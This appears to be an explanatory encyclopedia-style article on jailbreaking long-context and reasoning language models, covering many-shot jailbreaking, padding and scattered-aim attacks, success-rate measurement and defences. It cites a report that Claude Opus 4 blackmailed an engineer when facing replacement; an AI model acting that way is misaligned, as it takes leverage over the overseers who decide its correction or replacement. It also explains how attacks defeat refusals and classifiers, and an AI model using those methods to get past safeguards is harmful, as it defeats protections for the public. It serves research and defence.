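# Jailbreaks of long-context and reasoning AI models: causes, severity, withdrawal and disclosure

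## What a jailbreak is, and what long inputs and reasoning change

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains behaviour the developer meant them to block. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which take in text and continue it one small piece at a time. People have jailbroken chatbots since they first became available to the public. The severity of individual jailbreaks became a public question in June 2026, when a report of one led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5, then the newest model the AI company Anthropic offered to the general public.

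Unlike the chatbots of 2022, today's leading models can take in the equivalent of several books at once, and they usually write out some reasoning before they answer. Either feature might give attackers a way around the safeguards.

### Where refusals come from

Developers train a model to refuse requests only late in its training. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, which gives it broad abilities but no built-in safety rules. A second stage, post-training, shapes how it responds to people. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes the methods that developers usually combine. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of good replies, including refusals of dangerous requests, and adjust the model's weights (the billions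 of numbers that determine its output) until its replies resemble the examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies to the same question, and developers train the model to give more replies of the kind people preferred. In a newer variant, another AI system does much of the comparing, guided by written principles.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, safety training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities intact, so a model that refuses a blunt request may still comply when the request is reworded or put in another setting. Developers can train a model against each new trick, but if they push too hard, it starts refusing ordinary medical questions. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a policy paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, attributes the vulnerability to jailbreaks to machine learning itself, because a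 model learns an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse from a finite set of examples, and any such boundary will be wrong in some cases.

So developers put other layers of protection around the trained model. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks whatever it scores as dangerous. Some classifiers are themselves language models. Others, called linear probes, are far simpler, need much less computation, and read the model's internal calculations while it works. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that uses both. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so that they miss fewer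 harmful ones. As a result, a programmer with an innocent question about a bug may get no answer.

Training and classifiers act during a conversation. Analysts and automated systems can later monitor stored records for patterns that no single exchange reveals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives this monitoring as the reason the company keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, a rule some customers dislike.

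Account controls are the remaining layer. According to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's page for software developers who build on its models, the company can block an individual user over suspicious biological or chemical activity, and an organisation with repeated violations can lose access altogether. Account controls can also loosen restrictions. In the Frontier Model Forum's example, a developer might give verified medical researchers a version of a model that discusses pathogens more freely.

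Anthropic calls the combination "defense in depth", a security engineering term for using several barriers that are each imperfect but fail in different ways. A classifier may still catch a prompt that gets past the model's training, and a prompt that gets past both leaves a record. The later layers can shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working, though they cannot undo the first harmful answer.

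### Narrow and universal, single-turn and multi-turn

A jailbreak prompt has to defeat a safeguard, so not every surprising output is a jailbreak. Anthropic, for instance, leaves aside tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions placed ahead of a conversation. The company publishes those instructions anyway.

The most important difference among jailbreaks is breadth. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited tasks. Definitions vary in how wide that range must be. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Anthropic, writing about Fable 5, uses the term for a method that unblocks a wide range of capabilities within cybersecurity alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* requires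 the attack to draw answers to all eight questions on a fixed list, in about as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Readers therefore need to know which tasks testers had in mind to interpret a statement that they found no universal jailbreak.

A jailbreak's breadth matters because serious misuse tends to take many steps. In a document on its safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic assumes that someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon with a model's help would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A narrow jailbreak would get that person past one step but leave them stuck at the next. This argument is weaker when a single answer is enough to cause the harm.

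Jailbreaks also differ in how long they last within a conversation. A single-turn jailbreak needs only one turn, meaning one user message and the model's reply. A multi-turn jailbreak builds up over several turns or keeps working as the conversation continues. CNAS adds a further grade for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, running programs and reading the results. A technique that gets a model to write one forbidden paragraph may fail to keep an agent on a forbidden task for hours, so breadth and duration need separate tests.

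### What a long input contains

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, which are pieces of text, often whole words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and notes that the model's reply also takes up room in it. Anthropic estimates in *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens are about 500 pages. Its current model, Claude Fable 5.2, has a window of a million tokens, or about 2,500 pages at the same rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens for the model of that name.

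A harmless use would be to paste in a whole novel and ask in which chapter the heroine first mentions her brother. A long input can also build up gradually. In a conversation, the model receives each new turn together with all the previous ones, and an agent's window fills up with files, web pages and program output, much of which no user wrote or read. When a chat nears the limit, Claude's software can replace the earlier messages with a summary, which lets the conversation continue but removes their exact wording from the window. According to Anthropic's guide, accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

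Text in the context window can change what a model does as well as what it knows. Suppose a prompt lists twenty towns, each followed by its name spelled backwards, and ends with a twenty-first town. The model will very probably write that name backwards, although nobody stated the rule. Picking up a pattern from examples in the input is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a new conversation without the list starts with no trace of the rule. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* distinguishes knowledge that training has fixed in the weights from material that the context supplies.

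Refusal training belongs to the weights, then, and a pattern in the prompt belongs to the context. Both influence the next word.

### What a reasoning model does

A reasoning model is one trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. For example, when asked the arrival time of a train that leaves at 14:40 and takes 95 minutes, a direct-answer model gives the time immediately. A reasoning model might first write that an hour takes the train to 15:40 and that the remaining 35 minutes take it to 16:15, and then reply. If it had written 15:50 for the first step, it would probably have replied 16:25, because the model produces each new token based on everything already in its context window, including its own trace.

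*What Is Reasoning*, a software developer's blog post, explains that the trace is ordinary text, which the model has learned to write in a kind of scratchpad before the final answer and which other software then sorts into a separate stream. Most commercial systems never show users the full trace. OpenAI tells developers that a trace is hidden, may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, and still counts against the context window.

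How long a reasoning trace influences a conversation depends on the system. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 left reasoning from earlier turns out of later ones, while GPT-5.6 includes it. Anthropic's guide, as it stood around the time of Fable 5, also describes leaving out earlier reasoning, except while the model is in the middle of using a tool. When earlier reasoning is included, a step from the second turn can still affect the answer in the tenth.

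Models with long context windows now usually have reasoning too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, for example, lists a million-token window and reasoning that is always on. When a model has both, outsiders have difficulty telling which of the two a given jailbreak exploited.

### Attack success rate, and why attempts count

Researchers usually report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is normally the share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded, not the share of attempts, as the name might suggest. For example, a test might make ten attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. If 60 of the 1,000 replies are harmful, and those 60 are spread over 40 of the requests, the attack success rate is 6% by attempt and 40% by request.

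The gap widens with persistence. Suppose that each try at a request succeeds 2% of the time and that the tries are independent. A single try then fails with probability 0.98, and fifty tries all fail with probability 0.98 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64,

or about 64%. In general, with a chance p per try and K tries, it is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A developer who wanted to hold the chance over fifty tries below 5% would have to bring the rate per try down to about 0.1%. Comparisons between attacks go wrong for the same reason. At 1% per try, 392 tries succeed at least once with a probability of 98%, so a method that gets 392 tries will look far better than one that gets a single try, even if the two are equally good. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival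 under another.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) make clear in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the formula is a simplification. An attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Requests also differ in difficulty. If an attack succeeds 4% of the time per try on half the requests and never on the other half, the average is still 2%, but after fifty tries it will have succeeded on fewer than 44% of the requests. Laboratory experiments also leave out monitoring, which exists to catch patterns such as fifty refused attempts from one account.

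A person or, more often, a program must also decide which replies count as successes. A crude check looks for refusal phrases and counts every other reply as a success, including gibberish. Such errors accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of refusals and each request gets fifty independent tries, the judge will report a success on about 39% of requests even if the model refuses every time. The attack's settings also affect the success rate. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers should report results across the range of settings, because the best one can greatly overstate what the attack typically achieves. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of tries, the settings and the rule for judging success.

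### Why the two features might matter

A long input has room for more material that can shift a model's behaviour. If a short list of towns is enough to establish a rule for the next line, hundreds of pages could establish much stronger patterns, and some of those might make the model less likely to refuse. On this hypothesis, length matters only because it allows more of the content that weakens refusal.

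Length alone could also weaken refusals. If safety training mostly used short exchanges, the refusals it taught might carry over poorly to a request that follows half a million tokens of other text. That premise is a conjecture, since the Frontier Model Forum's account of refusal training describes the kinds of examples developers use but not their lengths. If unfamiliar length is the cause, pages of irrelevant, innocent text should weaken refusals too, whereas they should have little effect if the cause is content.

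A reasoning model's answer depends on its own reasoning as well as on the prompt. A model that answers directly has to either refuse or start complying within the first few words of its reply. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first, and in them it may recall the rule that applies or recognise a harmful request behind innocent wording. It may equally write down a reason to treat the case as an exception, and then comply. The mechanism is the same in both cases, so only experiments can show whether longer reasoning tends to make a model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests.

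## Many-shot jailbreaking: how examples in a long prompt weaken refusals

Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that examples in a long prompt can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker writes a fake dialogue in which an assistant answers many harmful questions, then adds the question they want answered. Each question-and-answer pair is called a "shot". Safety-trained models will usually still refuse after a handful of shots, but the models of 2023 often answered after a few hundred.

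Anil, Durmus and colleagues named the attack in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* and were the first to measure it systematically. Developers have long since replaced the models they tested, but later work still starts from their results. Other researchers had already tried the attack with a few examples, and longer context windows then made room for many more. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper, context windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some held a million a year later.

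### The 2024 experiments

Anil and colleagues attacked five models: Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. They tried to elicit three kinds of bad behaviour, each with its own set of questions. The first set consisted of requests for help with something harmful, such as running a disinformation campaign. The second consisted of yes/no questions that probe for traits like psychopathy. The third consisted of innocent questions, such as one about Cantonese opera, but the assistant in the invented dialogue answered them all with insults.

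On the harmful requests, which they put to Claude 2.0, the share of questions that drew a harmful answer rose as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

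The longest of these prompts had nearly 70,000 tokens, and the rates were still rising at that length. Claude 2.0 also classified the answers as harmful or harmless, and it agreed with human labels about 98% of the time. False positives can't explain the rise, because Claude 2.0 flagged almost no answers as harmful when the prompts had eight examples.

Other behaviours took fewer examples to elicit. About eight were enough to make Claude 2.0 insult users more than half the time, and with 256 it did so more than 90% of the time. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave psychopathic answers close to 100% of the time when shown enough examples.

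A separate group within the team repeated the test with its own code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of 200 requests to Claude 2.0, and adding other known jailbreaks to the prompt raised this to around 40%. The best earlier technique in HarmBench's own tests had a 2% success rate.

The examples did not have to match the subject of the final question. When Anil and colleagues asked questions about deception after examples only about discrimination, the attack failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked about as well as before. On most other subjects, the mismatch reduced the success rate, though more examples still helped. Apparently the model learned a general habit of complying, and needed varied examples to do so. This makes the attack more serious, because attackers wouldn't need to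 already have the kind of information they wanted. Anil and colleagues thought that a long and varied enough prompt might be a universal jailbreak.

The plain version of the attack required a developer interface, because the ChatGPT and Claude apps did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

### The power law

Counting harmful answers works poorly when they are rare. A test with a few hundred questions can't distinguish a chance of one in ten thousand from one in a million. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model assigned to a particular harmful reply, which they could read off even when the model would almost never have produced it. Across their tests, the results followed a simple formula:

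−log P = C · n^(−a) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt and P is the probability of the harmful reply. The left-hand side, the negative log-probability, is zero when the reply is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. Strictly, the formula describes the average of this value over many questions. C sets the starting point, and if K is zero, it equals the left-hand side with a single example. The exponent a determines how quickly additional examples take effect. K is the lower limit of the left-hand side, however many examples are added. With K = 3, for instance, P could never exceed e^(−3), or about 5%.

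This relationship is a power law. When K is zero and both axes are logarithmic, it appears as a straight line whose height depends on C and whose steepness depends on a, so researchers call C the intercept and a the slope.

Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Take a single yes/no question, with C = 8, a = 0.5 and K = 0. Raising n to the power −0.5 is the same as dividing by its square root, so

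- with 4 examples, −log P = 8/2 = 4, and P is about 2%;
- with 64 examples, −log P = 8/8 = 1, and P is about 37%;
- with 256 examples, −log P = 8/16 = 0.5, and P is about 61%.

Suppose that further safety training doubles C to 16. The attacker then needs four times as many examples for the same effect: 16 to reach 2%, 256 to reach 37%, and 1,024 to reach 61%. Suppose instead that training leaves C at 8 and halves the slope to 0.25. The probability at 256 examples is then about 14%, and the attacker needs 4,096 examples to reach 37% and more than 65,000 to reach 61%. Lowering the slope therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by a factor that grows with the target probability, whereas raising C multiplies it by the same factor at every target.

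Most real cases are less simple than the invented one, because a harmful reply that runs to a paragraph could be worded in countless ways. The probability of any exact wording is minute even if the model is certain to comply. For long replies, the formula therefore shows whether compliance is becoming more likely, but not how often it happens. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) found that this kind of measure was also an imperfect guide to how well a model performed on harmless tasks. The percentages in the table above are better evidence of practical danger.

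### The link to ordinary in-context learning

The formula also fitted tasks unrelated to safety. Anil and colleagues gave the model underlying Claude 2.0, before its safety training, increasing numbers of examples from six sets of questions on subjects such as logic and trivia. The probability of correct answers rose along the same kind of curve. This suggests that a many-shot jailbreak is in-context learning applied to a harmful pattern, but it doesn't prove it, because different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape.

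Two other findings support this. Larger models tend to be better at learning from examples, and within the Claude 2.0 family the larger ones had steeper slopes and complied after fewer harmful examples. Agarwal and colleagues found that, on harmless tasks, large numbers of examples could override biases a model had acquired in pretraining and worked about as well as fine-tuning, which changes the weights. This makes it less surprising that harmful examples can override a refusal.

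Anil and colleagues used a toy model to show what could explain the power-law curve. In it, one component averages information from all the examples, and the rest of the network responds to that average. An average over a few randomly chosen examples can be far from the true value, but its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. In the toy model, the gap between the attack's expected success rate and its limit therefore also shrinks roughly as 1/n, which is a power law. They left it to others to test whether real models work this way.

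In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They recorded the models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it reads) for the same harmful question as they increased the number of examples in the prompt from one to sixteen. With one example, the activations lay in the region typical of harmful requests. They moved away from that region with each increase, and at sixteen they lay among those typical of harmless requests, as if the models had gradually stopped classifying the question as harmful.

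Chen and colleagues argue that the examples act like a round of fine-tuning on harmful data, with an effect that lasts only as long as the prompt. The drift has been observed, but the comparison with fine-tuning rests on an approximation that holds only when the examples have a small effect. Their formula could account for the drift's direction, but because it averages over the examples, as written it doesn't explain why the drift grows with the number of examples.

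### Why more safety training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept C and the slope a while a model went through ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. C rose, so the model became less likely to misbehave after few or no examples, but the slope did not get flatter.

They then trained models on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples followed by a harmless reply, and tested them on prompts with up to thirty examples. Again, C rose and the slope stayed roughly the same. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of prompt gave the same result. Anthropic wrote that this training had "merely delayed" the jailbreak.

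A delay may be enough if the context window is short, since the attacker will run out of room, but it helps less in a long one. The 2024 prompts used about 340 tokens per example, so a window of a million tokens would hold nearly 3,000 examples, about fourteen times as many as the longest prompt in the table. With a slope of 0.5, as in the invented case, C would have to rise almost fourfold to make 3,000 examples no more effective than 205 had been. An attacker can also bring C back down by combining the method with another jailbreak.

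*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reports a more hopeful result from combining two measures. The first removes from the input the special markers that show where a user's turn ends and the model's begins, so that an invented dialogue looks less like a real one. The second fine-tunes the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal.

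They tested Llama 3.1 8B with prompts of up to 48 examples and had two other language models judge the replies. On one set of harmful questions, the original model replied appropriately to about 55%, and the fine-tuned one to 98%. On the insults test, fine-tuning raised the share of appropriate replies from 3–4% to 97% or more. Cleaning the input without fine-tuning stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but the model still insulted users more than half the time.

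Contrary to the 2024 findings, the slope also flattened. In three of the four datasets, more examples no longer made the fine-tuned model more likely to misbehave. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to their training data, which included attacks rewritten to get around the cleaning step. They report that without those attacks, the benefit did not carry over to new cases.

It is unclear whether the result extends to larger models or longer prompts, because the experiments used a small model and prompts of no more than 8,192 tokens. In the fourth dataset the slope was gentler but did not disappear, and Ackerman and Panickssery projected that jailbreaks would return at about 256 examples, or some 32,000 tokens. That is four times the experiments' limit but a small part of a million-token window. They also suspect that cleaning the input helped partly because such a small model had trouble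 following the disguised dialogue, which a larger model might be able to follow.

The fine-tuning did little harm in normal use. The model refused fewer innocent requests than before, learned from harmless examples just as well, and scored 7.73 on a standard conversation test against 7.85 for the original, a difference easily explained by chance. In long, ordinary conversations, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies in 52–59% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. The fine-tuned model's replies were still correct and safe, but they had lost some of the explanation and lists that people tend to like.

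### Defences that change or block the prompt

A developer can also add defensive text to the prompt without changing the model. Anil and colleagues warned the model, before and after the user's text, that the question might be an attempt to trick it. With 205 harmful examples in the prompt, this cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Placing twenty examples of refusals before the prompt instead lowered it only to 54%.

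Two per cent is a striking result for a warning of a few sentences. But Anil and colleagues did not measure how it affected responses to ordinary requests, and left that to future work. A model warned before every question that someone may be tricking it could well become more reluctant to discuss, say, medication doses.

Chen and colleagues found that the refusals in front probably did so little because of their position. Their defence adds a single fixed example, a harmful request with a refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the undefended attack succeeded on 63.5% of HarmBench requests. The success rate fell to 58% with the example at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the very end. The warning in the 2024 study also came partly at the end, which may be why it worked so well.

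The added refusal took only about 0.05 seconds per query and lowered Llama's average score on seven tests of general ability and long-document work slightly, from 33.9 to 33.6. The share of innocent but dangerous-sounding questions that it refused rose from 9% to 9.2%. Chen and colleagues compared this with two methods that retrain the model, MTSA and MUSE. Those lowered the average score to 31.3 and 32.1 and still let the attack succeed on at least a quarter of requests. MUSE also raised the refusal rate on innocent questions to 28%. Depending on the method, training against jailbreaks can therefore make a model much less useful than Ackerman and Panickssery found. Chen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how many examples the prompts contained, which is a reason for caution about their figures for the attack itself.

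The other option is to block the prompt before it reaches the model. A plain many-shot prompt is easy for a safety classifier to detect because it contains hundreds of harmful passages, where most jailbreaks have one. In the experiments for *Rapid Response* (2024), an input classifier blocked every plain many-shot attack, and the researchers got through only after adapting the attack to mislead the classifier. Such a classifier may also block legitimate prompts that look rather like an attack, such as a moderator's request to sort two hundred abusive messages.

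Limiting the length of the context window would be the surest defence against many-shot jailbreaking. Anthropic considered this in 2024 but preferred to look for a defence that still let users enter long inputs.

### Newer models

The attack still worked a year later on Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's most capable model. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, an article on its May 2025 release, reported that the model remained vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks even after several rounds of additional safety training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, has a section on the model's susceptibility to jailbreaks.

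In May 2026, Chen and colleagues published tests of models from 2024 and 2025. Many-shot prompts succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the refusal that Chen and colleagues added cut that to between 4% and 5%. With 256 examples, the rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 were 10.7% and 12.1%. These rates are far below Claude 2.0's in 2024, though the questions and the judges were different. Success rates still tended to rise with the number of examples.

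By then, other attacks were more dangerous to the same models. Crescendo, which leads a conversation towards a harmful request over several turns, succeeded on 46% of requests to GPT-4o and 57% to Gemini 2.5 Pro. X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, succeeded on 89% to GPT-4o. Neither attack needs hundreds of harmful examples, so a filter has less to detect.

The clearest figure for a current-generation model comes from *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), whose follow-up tests included many-shot prompts with 256 examples on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the prompts succeeded, but OpenAI's filters blocked them before the model could answer. The result therefore reflects the filters and doesn't show how the model itself would have responded.

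Broader tests from 2026 don't settle that either. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a July study for the safety research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models with combinations of 67 known jailbreak ingredients, one of which was a few invented examples of the model having already complied. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Out of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even when experts chose the combinations. But planting a few examples is quite different from filling the context window with hundreds, and it is hard to tell how much any one ingredient contributed to a combined attack.

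Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs it decides whether to use a filter. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight of these models with single-turn attacks. Across all eight, unsafe replies rose from 11% to 19% under attack, and the three smallest models did worst. Maple and colleagues keep the exact set of attacks secret to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell whether it included a long run of harmful examples. Safety fine-tuning such as Ackerman and Panickssery's would be included in every downloaded copy of a model, but as they acknowledge, anyone who has the weights can also train it away.

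## Refusal in long documents and long agent sessions

A many-shot prompt is long because it is full of harmful examples, so its success doesn't show whether length alone weakens refusals. In 2025, researchers who tried other kinds of filler found that harmless text sometimes weakened refusals too, though rarely on its own and not in every model. By 2026, most leading models still refused harmful requests stated openly in a long document, but they refused much less often when they had to piece the request together themselves.

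### Harmless text in place of harmful examples

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material and ended each with one of 50 clearly harmful questions. Some prompts contained harmful questions and answers, as in the original attack. Others contained harmless questions and answers, ordinary prose or meaningless filler. To separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of length, they also filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, all open-weight models from 2024.

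The success rate depended more on prompt length than on the number of examples. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text did about as well or better. The success rate peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens (a page or two), then fell, and rose again near the maximum length.

The main experiments also opened with a malicious instruction. When Kim and colleagues used a neutral one, the models mostly resisted, though they complied somewhat more often near the maximum length. The results are therefore good evidence that length changes how well another jailbreak works, but much weaker evidence that length alone can jailbreak a model.

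The *LongSafety* benchmark (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is closer to everyday use. It paired 1,543 risky instructions with web documents on the same subject, averaging 5,424 words, and tested 16 models on each instruction with and without its document. All 16 gave fewer safe answers with the document, but part of the drop comes from the scoring. With a document, a model was scored as safe only if it answered safely twice, once with the instruction before the text and once with it after. Even if the document had no effect, and the two answers were independent, the safe rate would fall to the square of the rate without the document, which is shown in the last column below.

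| Model | Safe, instruction alone | Safe, with document | Expected from the scoring rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 54.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% | 30.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 55.1% |

The rule could account for most of the drop for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, but less than a third of it for Llama 3.1 8B.

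Lu and colleagues then replaced the documents with random words or unrelated documents of the same length. All four models, two from the GPT-4o family and two from the Llama 3.1 family, were least safe with the relevant document, but the kind of text made little difference for the Llama models. When the amount of relevant text was increased in a further test, the Llama models became steadily less safe, while the GPT-4o models became much less safe within the first 500 words and then hardly changed. The Llama models seem to have been affected by the length of the text, and the GPT-4o models by its subject matter.

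### When ability falls as well

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured both whether models refused tasks and how well they could do them. They gave four models harmful and harmless multi-step tasks using software tools, and padded the input with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. Both measures matter because a model that no longer refuses is of little use to an attacker if it can no longer do the task.

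Padding affected the models differently. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused far less often at 200,000 tokens, though the paper gives its refusal rate at that length as both 10% and roughly half the starting rate. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

The models' ability mostly fell too. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, so its loss of refusals was of almost no use to an attacker at that length. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed less, but its results are more worrying. It lost only about ten percentage points on harmless tasks, and with up to 50,000 tokens of padding it did slightly better on harmful ones, possibly because it refused a little less.

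Most of these figures come from tests that added random tokens as padding after the task, which is unlike a normal session. For GPT-4.1-nano, coherent text did less damage than random tokens, and padding before the task did less than padding after it.

A rising refusal rate may not mean that a model is safer, because a model that has lost track of its task may also decline to answer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on harmless questions that contained a false assumption. Claude Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000, and Claude Sonnet 5's reached 78.8% at 512,000. Hadeliya and colleagues also suspected that something other than safety training had triggered some of the refusals they counted.

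### Open requests and scattered aims

The most informative test from 2026 is Fu, Shahgir and colleagues' *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which placed 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in up to 64,000 tokens of text from old books. In one version, the request appeared word for word, so the model only had to find it. In the others, the text contained only separate pieces of information, which the model had to combine to work out what the user wanted. The averages for 15 models were as follows.

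| Share of answers judged safe | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request stated openly | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Request pieced together | 55% | 43% | 42% |

When requests stated their harmful aim openly, length alone lowered the average refusal rate by about five percentage points. More than half of that drop came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which fell from 100% to 55%. Scattering the aim across the input lowered refusal far more, even with no added text. Adding text then lowered it further, mostly within the first 16,000 tokens. Between the shortest and longest inputs, GPT-5.2 fell only from 85% to 78%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 81% to 52%.

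In these percentages, an answer counts as safe unless it fully carried out the request, so some "safe" answers may have been confused or incomplete. To test how much confusion mattered, Fu and colleagues scattered harmless aims in the same way and asked the open-weight model GPT-oss-20b to work them out. It succeeded 95–100% of the time, even at 64,000 tokens. When the scattered aims were harmful, only 40–53% of its answers at that length were safe. Apparently the model could usually work out what the user wanted but often failed to refuse. Longer reasoning helped the larger GPT-oss-120b, which gave safe answers at 64,000 tokens 12% of the time on its lowest reasoning setting and 63% on its highest.

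### Possible causes

One explanation is that safety training used mainly short examples, so refusals carry over poorly to long inputs. *LongSafety* (2024), an earlier project with the same name as the benchmark, tested this by fine-tuning models on long safety examples, which improved safety in both long and short contexts. Combining short safety examples with ordinary long texts did not make models safe in long contexts. These results support the explanation fairly directly, although the models are now old.

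Diluted attention is another candidate. When a language model produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. The share that goes to a safety instruction is

share = W / (W + T)

where W is the instruction's total weight before this scaling and T is the total for everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instruction has 100 tokens with a weight of 10 each, and that all other tokens have a weight of 1. With 1,000 other tokens the instruction gets half the attention, and with 100,000 it gets about 1%.

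*Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) uses this kind of formula to argue that a model's attention to safety instructions must shrink as its own reasoning grows, and calls this inevitable for a common type of model. That seems too strong, because a model can learn to give irrelevant text almost no weight, and the 95% safe rate on open requests at 64,000 tokens suggests that many models detect one dangerous sentence in a long book.

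Experiments on safety classifiers support dilution better. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed a harmful passage in harmless Wikipedia text and tested 15 classifiers, counting different settings of the same classifier separately. On average, they caught 76% of the passages when the whole text had about 250 words and 25% when it had about 32,000. When copies of the harmful passage replaced the Wikipedia text, the rate fell only from 85% to 68%. Length alone therefore had some effect, but dilution had a much larger one.

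Chen, Wu and Hu also looked inside six of the classifiers and found that, over the same range of lengths, attention to the harmful passage fell to between a third and a fifth of its starting level. Removing the surrounding text raised detection from 48% to 70%, while keeping an equal amount of random surrounding text instead lowered it to 24%. These interventions are good evidence that dilution causes classifiers to miss harmful passages, but it is less clear whether dilution also explains lost refusals in the models themselves.

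The remaining explanation is that no single part of the input looks harmful. Fu and colleagues tested this most directly by keeping the aim fixed and changing only how it appeared in the input. This change had the largest effect of anything they varied. The cause is also the hardest to remove, because a model that refused every innocent-looking part would be useless. They tried two versions of a small model with extra safety training. The better one raised the rate of safe responses from 34% to 82% when the aim was scattered across the input, but it also refused 41% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%.

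### Why agents raise the stakes

Agents routinely process long inputs, and outsiders may have written some of that material. An agent's mistakes can also have immediate effects, such as sending a file to the wrong person. *History Anchors* (2026) found that unsafe earlier steps in an agent's record can steer its later choices, and that stronger models were more susceptible.

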